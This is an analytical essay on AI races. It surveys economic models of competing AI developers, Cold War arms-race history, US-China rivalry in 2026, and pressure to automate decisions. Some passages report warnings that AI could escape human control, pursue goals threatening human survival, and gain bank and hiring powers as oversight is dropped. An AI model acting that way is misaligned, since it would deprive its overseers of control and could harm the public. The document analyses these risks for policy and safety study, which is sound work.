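*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, quantifies the difference between a race and a common rule. Gan's model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human experts in every field. Three companies each choose a fixed share of their computing power for capability research, use 5% for safety research, and use the rest to serve customers. Total computing power doubles every six months.

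In this model, delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer. The first effect is larger in Gan's main scenario, so a month of delay reduces risk.

A company that waits a month loses 0.25% of its value because later profits are worth less, and another 2.5% because it becomes less likely to win the commercial prize, for a total of 2.75%. But each company counts only its own loss from a disaster, which is a third of the industry's. It will therefore wait only if the delay cuts cumulative hazard by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, all three companies wait together, so nobody's chance of the prize changes and the benefit to all three counts. The industry then accepts a month's delay if it cuts the hazard by just 0.25 points.

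Gan divides the racing company's 8.3 points into 0.25 for impatience, 0.5 for the externality and 7.5 for the contest over the prize. Removing the externality, the contest or both from the model gives these outcomes.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Contest without the externality** | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
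| **Externality without the contest** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule in the last row is close to a halt. The companies still finish within six years only because their computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold in the meantime, so that even 0.06% of it eventually exceeds everything they had at the start. A rule that may delay completion by at most twelve months can lower the chance of catastrophe only to 47%. The rule also maximises the companies' joint value, not the public's, because the model leaves out benefits to customers and losses to people outside the industry.

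All these figures follow from a scenario's assumptions and are not estimates of real risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says the inputs are illustrative. The model also does not measure how strongly the prize drives real companies. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then makes the contest just strong enough to produce that choice. This method attributes to the contest any racing that impatience and the externality cannot explain, even if a company actually raced because it underestimated the danger.

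The contest's share of the extra danger also depends on the order in which Gan removes the two causes. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over both orders is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. The contest adds 2.5 points to what a company demands for a month's delay if the company counts the industry's whole loss, but 7.5 points if it counts only a third of that loss.

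These shares fall when the race is less dangerous to begin with. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first, 20% when Gan removes it second, and 44% on average. When the starting risk is below about 12%, impatience and the externality alone are enough to make companies use more than half their computing power for research. So only someone who already thinks the race is very dangerous has reason to see competition for the prize as the main cause of the hurry.

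### What one company's restraint achieves

In Gan's model, if one of the three companies cuts its research to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, and stays there, the other two respond by cutting theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction achieved when the limit binds all three. If one company cuts only to 10%, the chance falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

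The rivals slow down because each is now more likely to win the prize without hurrying and has more to lose from a disaster. But this holds only if the prize is large compared with what a company keeps if it loses but survives. With three companies, the prize must be worth more than three times that amount for the others to slow down when one slows slightly. With four companies, it must be worth more than eight times that amount. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were more hopeful that a committed company could slow its rivals, but Gan's result shows that whether rivals slow down or speed up depends on what losers keep.

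The three companies in Gan's model would not keep a promise to follow the common rule, because each could gain by breaking it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep such a promise by threatening to resume the race if another firm breaks it. Gan's companies can't make that threat because each chooses one research share for the whole period. Gan's model therefore probably understates what voluntary restraint could achieve between companies that can observe each other. Gan notes that it leaves out, among other things, companies changing strategy and seeing who is ahead.

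Requiring more safety work lowers the risk far less on its own than it would with a common rule on research. If every company must use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the racing companies raise their research share to 75%, the most the requirement allows. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on research, it would be 4.1%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments from September 2026, can lower risk but will not slow the race.

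### Racing at an expected loss

Two rivals, like the ten firms in the earlier example, may race even though both expect to lose by it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan compares the payoffs from deploying AGI first and from letting a rival do so. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, deployment costs 10, and there is an even chance of a disaster in which each side loses 150. Deploying is worth 50 − 75 − 10 = −35 on average. Letting the rival deploy is worse, at −75, because the disaster is just as likely and there is no prize, so both sides race.

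A worse disaster does not change either side's decision. If each side would lose 1,500, deploying is worth −710 and letting the rival deploy is worth −750, so deploying first is still better by 40. Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which a side deploys despite expecting a loss. In this example, it runs from 20 to 170 when each side would lose 150 in the disaster, and from 20 to 1,520 when each would lose 1,500.

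Distrust makes the pressure stronger. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 50% chance of deploying safely and its rival has only 40%. If a disaster would mean a loss of 150, the advantage of going first rises from 40 to 55. If the loss would be 1,500, the advantage rises to 190. The developers who fear disaster most then have the strongest reason to hurry, as long as they trust themselves more than their competitors. Two rivals can both reason this way, even though at least one of them must be wrong about being safer.

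As with the ten firms, the argument fails if holding back reduces the danger. Tan rules this out by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy. If the rival would wait too, the choice is between deploying now for −35 and deploying later with better odds, since more research time makes success more likely in Tan's model. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have this option, which is why greater danger favours restraint in their model but has no effect in Tan's. Tan's result describes the last stage of a race between rivals who have given up on influencing each other, and is not evidence that they had to reach that stage.

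Tan considers a penalty for unsafe deployment as a remedy. To make a developer as careful as would be best for both sides together, the penalty would have to equal twice the loss each side would suffer in a disaster. The developer would have to deposit the money beforehand, because nobody could collect it after a global catastrophe. Tan accepts that no company or state could afford the full amount, but a smaller deposit would still make early deployment less attractive.

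### Why information can calm a race or speed it up

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is safest when no team knows anything about capabilities, including its own. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The results differ because the models differ in whether a developer can react to what it learns.

Each team in the Armstrong model chooses its level of safety once, and its capability is fixed beforehand. A team with information about its rivals can learn that one is close, which makes cutting corners more worthwhile, but it can't learn that a rival has started to cut corners while there is still time to respond. Secrecy therefore has no downside in that model, because there is no agreement for it to undermine. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

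In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms use information to check on each other's conduct. To study secrecy, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm deploys a new system a fixed time after developing it, and that the rival can't see it until then. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to full speed builds up a lead during this delay. If *g* is 0.5 and the delay is one year, the lead is worth half a year of full-speed development by the time the rival notices. The rival can then start racing, but it can't undo the lead.

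Pacing can last with longer lags when the danger is greater, so transparency matters most when the danger is only just large enough to make restraint worthwhile. With the values used earlier, pacing can last at a hazard rate of 2.1% only if systems stay hidden for less than about seven months. The limit rises to nearly three years at 2.5% and a little over six years at 3%. From 5% upwards, pacing can last with any lag. Below 2%, it cannot last even with no lag, because the firms prefer to race anyway.

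The exact limits deserve little weight, because the model treats a hidden system as harmless and unprofitable until the firm deploys it. It leaves out accidents with systems that a firm uses only internally, and the help those systems give to its research. The direction of the result is more secure, because a longer period of secrecy gives a cheater more time to get ahead, whatever the numbers. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

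Faster information does not always help, even when rivals can react to it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) changes the earlier set-up so that a firm that stops cannot restart. After both firms stop, the danger ends and they keep earning from the technology they have. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, competition pushes the frontier only up to a definite limit. At that limit, a firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too.

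This reasoning is weaker when news travels slowly, because a firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. In the paper's numerical example, the hazard rate is 1 per unit of time, which means a 63% chance of disaster in each unit, and the delay has to average more than 15 units for this equilibrium to exist. When the danger is that great and each firm trusts the other to be rational, slow news alone is a weak reason to race forever.

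Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm might face a rival that will never stop, whatever it sees. If the probability that a rival is rational is too low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even when both firms are in fact rational. With somewhat more trust, the firms could either both stop immediately or race forever. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

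In the middle of this range, a modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than none, while a large one would help. A firm that has agreed to stop on a certain date could keep going until it has confirmed that its rival stopped. Faster news makes this cheating less risky, because the firm spends less time in danger before it finds out. But a firm also loses less by stopping first when news is faster, because a rational rival follows sooner. In the example, when a firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, a joint stop is possible if news takes more than 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. Between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is an endless race. Below 0.56, a stop becomes possible again.

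That finding depends on stops being permanent. A firm that can restart risks less by stopping first, because it can resume if its rival doesn't stop too. A pause in AI development is closer to a reversible stop, at least while the company keeps its staff and chips. Fudenberg and Koh say their limit on the frontier no longer applies when firms can restart, because threats to resume could then support either a longer race or an earlier stop.

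Secrecy can also prevent a race from starting. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of South Africa, which began a hidden nuclear programme in 1971, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Its rivals did not know how far behind they were and did not start programmes of their own in response. The example is less relevant to frontier AI developers, who already know that they are competing and publish much about their capabilities.

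Rivals can learn from an evaluator's report on a company's internal systems both whether the company has kept to an agreed pace and how close they are to overtaking it. The first piece of information is valuable when there is some restraint to protect; otherwise, the report may only show that the contest is close. Timing also matters, according to Tan. Reliable monitoring lets a leader relax while its rivals are far behind, but near the end it can show a follower that it is about to lose, and the follower may then deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

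Publishing the research would change the race more than publishing reports about it. Gan considers an ideal case in which every company releases all its findings about capabilities at once. The companies then share a single frontier, so none can get ahead, which ends both the contest and the externality. In the ordinary race, a company that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only a third of the harm. On a shared frontier, the same work brings everyone's arrival forward by only a third as much as it would have brought forward the company's own. The company's benefit therefore also falls to a third, matching the share of the harm it counts. Each company then wants the same slow pace that the common rule would set.

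This is the most surprising result in Gan's paper and the one furthest from practice. It requires companies to publish their research immediately and completely. A delay gives the publisher a head start, and if companies withhold research, they again have a reason to hurry. The result also covers only companies within one country. The findings they publish would also reach foreign rivals, and the model leaves out how those rivals would use them.

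## Rival states and the record of past arms races

A government that falls behind a hostile power may fear for the country's survival, whereas a company that loses a race can close or find another business. That fear may lead the government to rush the development of a dangerous technology even if it doesn't want to dominate anyone.

### Arming out of fear

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of the security dilemma in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Two states that want only to be safe can still get into an arms race, because each can see the other's forces but not the intention behind them.

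Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on the weapons. If defending is easier than attacking, a state can protect itself with fewer forces than it would need to conquer its neighbour. If other states can also tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, it can do so without alarming them. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier and the same weapons serve both purposes.

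*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to place an AI race among the more dangerous arms races. Governments cannot count AI capability as they count planes and missiles, and existing tests measure it poorly. Some analysts also expect AI to favour attackers, for example by locating the submarines and mobile launchers that a country needs to answer a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence. Even if he is right, a government that wrongly fears a first strike can still be quick to shoot in a crisis. On the other hand, leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war to stop a rival from building it.

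### Two equations for an arms race

In the 1930s the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described the spiral with two equations. If *x* and *y* are the yearly military spending of two states, their spending changes at these rates:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's spending, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly the cost of its own weapons limits each state's spending. The constants *g* and *h* represent grievances, which push spending up regardless of what the rival does.

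Suppose both states start by spending $20 billion a year, with *a* and *b* at 0.5 and grievances worth $5 billion. If each reacts to the other with a coefficient of 0.4, spending at first rises by 8 − 10 + 5 = $3 billion a year. The increases shrink as costs mount and stop when spending reaches $50 billion a year, where 20 − 25 + 5 = 0. If the coefficient is 0.6, spending at first rises by $7 billion a year, and the increases keep growing.

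| Reaction to the rival's spending | Start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.4** | $20 billion | $39 billion | $46 billion |
| **0.6** | $20 billion | $140 billion | $467 billion |

In general, spending levels off if *ab* is greater than *kl*, and otherwise it keeps growing. Since only the product of the two reactions matters for this, one state can end a runaway race by itself. If it halves its reaction from 0.6 to 0.3 while its rival's stays at 0.6, its spending settles at about $57 billion and its rival's at about $79 billion, so it has to tolerate being outspent.

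Richardson said that his equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. They also cover only the size of each state's arms effort. A state could spend more every year and still test each weapon thoroughly, so an arms race in Richardson's sense need not make states less careful.

### When the technology itself is dangerous

Stafford and colleagues also let states choose how careful to be. In their model, two states advance at random through three levels of knowledge about a technology. At the third level, a state can use the technology safely and win. Before that, each state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or (at the second level) use a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hits both states. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −*e*, where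 *e* is enmity. Enmity is always below 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

Waiting makes the technology safer, so a state's only reason to use it early is that its rival may win or cause a disaster first. The table shows an awkward consequence for safety research. It gives the model's solutions at three levels of risk for a low-enmity race from Stafford and colleagues, with *e* at 0.3 and one state ahead.

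| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **16%** | Both use it at once | 17% |
| **18%** | The laggard waits and the leader uses the weaker version; if they draw level, both use the most powerful one | 9% |
| **22%** | Both wait; if they draw level, both use the weaker version | 4% |

If engineers reduced the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16%, a disaster would become four times as likely, because the states would stop holding back. Even if engineers reduced that risk to 8%, the chance of disaster would be near 9%. Economists call this response to lower risk "risk compensation". It resembles Fudenberg and Koh's finding that companies may stop pacing when overshooting the safety threshold becomes less dangerous.

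Bitter enemies already use their most powerful versions of AI at higher levels of risk than mild rivals do, so making those versions safer is more likely to help them. A scientist therefore has a counterintuitive reason to share modest safety advances with a bitter enemy but to wait for larger ones before sharing with a mild rival. To decide, the scientist would need to know how hostile the two governments really are.

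A state's position in the race also changes the risk it accepts. In another of the paper's examples, technical progress is slow, and each attempt by the laggard has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster, while the leader's weaker version has a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard waits, and the race ends in disaster about 7% of the time. At 0.9, the chance of disaster rises to 41% because the laggard gambles. The leader will probably win if the laggard waits, and the laggard considers losing almost as bad as a disaster. If the laggard catches up, the chance of disaster falls to about 7%, because it can compete with a version it understands.

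A laggard with no real hope of winning gives up, which is often the safest situation. Other countries could in principle reduce the risk by helping the leader get further ahead or by helping the laggard catch up. Stafford and colleagues caution against relying on either approach and suggest that reducing enmity, which never makes the race more dangerous in their model, may be more effective.

### Cold War weapons

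States have taken many risks in developing military technology, but it is often hard to tell how much rivalry contributed. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Stafford and colleagues recount that later work found errors in his calculations, but that some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb had helped drive the project, but Germany surrendered two months before the test, so that fear cannot explain why the physicists went ahead. The war with Japan and the momentum of a huge project are better explanations.

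The "missile gap" shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can feed an arms race. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of such missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Secret spy flights had given President Eisenhower reasons to doubt the gap, but he could not make them public. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed Soviet launch sites, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which put the United States ahead.

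Kennedy's government nevertheless deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The build-up also made the Soviet Union less secure, which was one of Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962. Rivalry was a cause of the build-up, but so were an election and an air force that wanted more missiles. The case fits Richardson's equations better than the claim that competition reduces care, because it shows that the United States built more missiles, not that it built them carelessly.

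Eisenhower is a closer example of competition lowering safety, because he accepted more danger in order to fight a rival more effectively. He authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded and they could not reach him in time. According to Stafford and colleagues, he knew that this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command" starting a war.

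The United States also traded safety for readiness with its bombers. For much of the 1960s it kept B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs in the air day and night, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. The air force knew the danger, because in January 1961 a B-52 had broken up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding.

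On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling plane above Palomares in Spain. Seven airmen died, and four hydrogen bombs fell, one of them into the sea. Conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the surrounding land. McNamara proposed ending the armed flights that year because missiles and early-warning radar now served much of their purpose. The military leadership objected, and they compromised on fewer flights. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 caught fire and crashed near the Thule air base in Greenland. One crew member died, and the conventional explosives in its four bombs went off and contaminated the ice. The armed flights stopped after this crash.

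Much of the risk from the flights fell on people in Spain and Greenland, who had no say in them. Rivalry explains why the flights began, but it explains their last two years less well, because McNamara was just as worried about the Soviet Union as the generals were and still thought the flights unnecessary. Despite the rivalry, weapons designers had also taken precautions so that an accidental detonation of the conventional explosives should not set off a nuclear explosion, and it did not at Palomares or Thule.

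In 1969 President Nixon ended the biological weapons programme of the United States, the Soviet Union's main rival. Both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, and the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit that the military was responsible until 1992. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it.

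Some Soviet officials believed that the American programme had continued in secret. A state can evidently keep racing against a rival that has stopped if it does not believe the rival has done so. Rivalry can therefore help explain why the plant was making anthrax, but it is a much weaker explanation for the missing filter. A missing filter is an ordinary industrial failure, and secrecy protected the plant from outside inspectors and an angry public. The Soviet system also produced the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, at a power station that was not competing with anyone.

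### The race to the moon

In the space race, both rivals suffered fatal accidents within three months. On 27 January 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at high pressure, and the cabin contained a lot of flammable material, which the crew had complained about. The hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not get out in time. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel. An internal review in 1965 had criticised the contractor's work.

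Competition with the Soviet Union led directly to Kennedy's promise to land on the moon before 1970, which put the programme under constant time pressure. But after the Apollo 1 fire, NASA spent 21 months redesigning the spacecraft before flying another crew and still reached the moon in July 1969, so the deadline had left room for more care than NASA took before the fire. Familiarity with the danger explains the lack of care at least as well as time pressure does, since earlier American spacecraft had used pure oxygen without a fatal fire.

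The case for blaming rivalry is stronger for Soyuz 1, which killed Vladimir Komarov on 24 April 1967 when its parachutes failed. All three attempts at an uncrewed test flight of the new spacecraft had gone badly. The Soviet Union had not sent anyone into space for two years, while the United States had flown ten crews, and Soviet leaders wanted a success in the revolution's fiftieth anniversary year. The Soviet Union looks like the laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that gambles when it is behind but can still win. However, the anniversary was a domestic motive, and historians dispute some of the more dramatic accounts of engineers' warnings.

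Secrecy made it harder for the United States and the Soviet Union to learn from each other's mistakes. A Soviet trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died in a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber in 1961, but the Soviet Union did not reveal this until the 1980s. Knowing about his death might not have saved the Apollo 1 crew, because American laboratories had already had oxygen fires.

Spaceflight also suggests that an organisation can put its schedule ahead of safety without a close foreign rival. Fourteen people died when the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia* were lost in 1986 and 2003, long after the race to the moon had ended. Before the *Challenger* launch, managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold weather.

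Stafford and colleagues cite more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, when the military was rapidly changing its aircraft. Some of those deaths would have happened without the rush, because far more people were flying. The United States may also have been right to take less care than in peacetime and accept the other deaths, since slower training and production could have led to more deaths at the front.

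### Restraint between the same rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union also took precautions that made their weapons less ready for use. In 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe so that no one could arm them without a code. The locks reduced the danger of an unauthorised launch but created some risk of delay in a war, and the United States adopted them without any promise from the Soviet Union.

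Agreements were easier to reach when each side could check that the other was complying. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped nuclear tests in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed them in 1961 and the United States soon followed. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war, the three agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, most of which they could detect from abroad. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The arms race continued with underground tests, but the public was exposed to much less radioactive fallout, which shows that rivals can agree to make their competition safer without ending it.

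Arms agreements from 1972 differed in how easily compliance could be checked. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences and long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. The ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it on a large scale. That year the two countries also agreed on rules to prevent collisions between their warships, which directly benefited both navies even if relations stayed bad.

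A leader can also offer something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which a laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. Such a deal can be self-enforcing because each side loses something by breaking it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. The arrangement suits nuclear power, which can be partly separated from bombs, better than general-purpose AI, where a shared discovery may help with everything.

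These cases show that restraint is possible between rivals, but they are not a random sample. Historians remember crashes, leaks and treaties better than years in which a weapons laboratory took ordinary care, so nobody can calculate from these cases how often competition lowers safety.

### What the statistics measure

Statistical research on arms races has mostly been about whether they lead to war. Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) covers 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that occurred during an arms race, and only 3 of the other 71.

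The difference is very large, but it depends heavily on how one counts. Wallace split large wars into many pairs of countries, so the two world wars supplied most of the cases. Paul Diehl (1983) used different rules for counting disputes and measuring arms build-ups. In his data, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and about 77% of the wars had no such build-up before them. Even a reliable correlation would not show whether arms races cause wars or states arm because they expect war.

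Neither result is much evidence about how carefully weapons were developed. A race could end peacefully after several near-disasters, as the Cold War did, and Wallace's method would count it as a success. Two countries could also go to war with weapons that both had tested thoroughly. To measure care, researchers would need accident rates, testing times or safety spending for similar programmes with and without close rivals, and much of that information is secret.

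### Are the United States and China racing?

Supporters of an American lead argue that falling behind would be more dangerous than hurrying. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes advanced Chinese AI as "a serious and growing threat" to American security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

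The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment, and can negotiate international rules from a position of strength. The Armstrong model supports the point about safety, because the leader there takes more care when its lead is larger. But the leader has to want to use its lead for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so, that China might attack before it lost the race, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. In Stafford and colleagues' model, another danger is that a capable and hostile laggard will gamble.

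The economist Kenneth Rogoff agrees that the United States and China are in an arms race but rejects the conclusion that America should speed up. He argues in *The AI arms race is putting safety last* (Pearls and Irritations) that if China can copy or steal each breakthrough, the race has no end and lasting safety requires cooperation. If he is right, America's lead would never last long enough to be used as Aschenbrenner wants.

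Other researchers think that talk of a race helps to create one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that such talk could do harm even if nobody was racing, by spreading fear and making it harder to discuss safety and cooperation. They also warned that it could persuade governments to start a real race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

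Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies have used the idea of a race with China. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill on AI safety testing said it would let China take the lead. Companies have a motive to exaggerate, but their claims could still be true, so the evidence about China itself matters more.

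Some of that evidence counts against a race to superintelligence. According to Transformer, China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, focuses on using AI across the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has not pooled the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would probably require. Chinese developers also have far less money. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

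But economic plans reveal little about secret military work, and companies can race even if their government has not told them to. Zhou Li's essay on the state of AI, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), describes an escalating contest between models and a narrowing gap between the two countries. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that other Chinese developers also speak openly about AI that improves itself. His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

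Much of the disagreement about an AI race between China and the United States is about its goal. There is good evidence that Chinese and American developers compete to have better models and more users, which is enough to make it a race. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate the world. American policy has not been consistent with such a race either, since the US government has allowed China to buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence.

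Belief in a race could still create one. Transformer reports that the American AI plan of 2025, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, came out while experts were meeting in Shanghai. A Chinese participant said that the plan made life very hard for people in China who argued for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but it describes a small-scale security dilemma, in which a statement meant to protect one country's position weakened advocates of caution in the other.

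### What China said in the autumn of 2026

Chinese warnings about AI became more explicit in 2026. In September, The Straits Times (2026) reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that worried researchers at Anthropic. In October, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) noted that an official Chinese safety framework warned of a self-accelerating trend in AI.

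The strongest statement came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 also warned that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website, 求是网 (2026), repeated the warning eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*.

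In the essay, Qing Yuan also blames rivalry for the lack of cooperation. Qing Yuan writes that "certain countries" have imposed repeated rounds of export controls and formed exclusive clubs, which has reduced trust between the major powers and blocked work on military AI and joint risk assessment. Qing Yuan asks governments not to put their own security above that of others, which is close to Jervis's advice for escaping the security dilemma, and proposes starting with cooperation on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

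According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slower development. China also has an interest in the argument, because weaker export controls would help it catch up, so the essay could reflect a sincere fear of disaster, a wish for better chips, or both.

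Three days later, Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The fuller Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), reports that Trump named superintelligence as an area for closer cooperation. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

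Bessent argued for an American lead in the same interview, and insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". The 1963 test ban partly supports him, since it shows that rivals can agree on one precaution while they continue to compete. But the parties to that ban could detect most violations from abroad, and neither government can yet monitor the other's AI training that way.

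## What competition does to the AI systems that groups use against each other

Competition can make rivals' AI systems more dangerous even if the rivals test them as thoroughly as before. It gives rivals reasons to let the systems make more decisions on their own, to train them harder to win, and to copy whichever version wins most often.

### Handing over decisions to keep up

A group that has a person approve each decision acts more slowly than one that doesn't. Suppose two hostile states use AI to detect attacks and propose responses. The software takes five seconds, and an officer takes two minutes to check its proposal. While an attack takes ten minutes to arrive, the officer has enough time. Then one state lets software direct its drones without waiting for orders, and the other's warning time drops to one minute. The second state must now respond too late or drop the check. If it drops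 the check, its own forces become faster, so the first state has less time too. This is a security dilemma about response time instead of weapons, and both states can end up without a check even if neither trusts its software more than it did at the start.

The pressure to automate is weaker where a slow response still works. A state with missiles on hidden submarines can retaliate hours after a nuclear attack, so it has less need to automate that decision than to automate its air defences. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). But language models may still shape the assessments and options those humans receive. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear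 war*, warn that current systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. If software draws up the list of options and a leader has only minutes to choose, the leader is formally in control but has little chance to notice what the list leaves out.

A government might also delegate when it has plenty of time, because giving up control could itself be an advantage. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more believable because humans have less control over them.

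Companies can hand control to AI gradually. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a scenario in which a company's AI writes targeted adverts from detailed instructions. At first, people check the results carefully. After months or years without needing to make a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. It then replaces the detailed instructions with a request for a new campaign based on past successes, and eventually gives the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. In this scenario, companies that refuse to give AI this much control lose business to their competitors.

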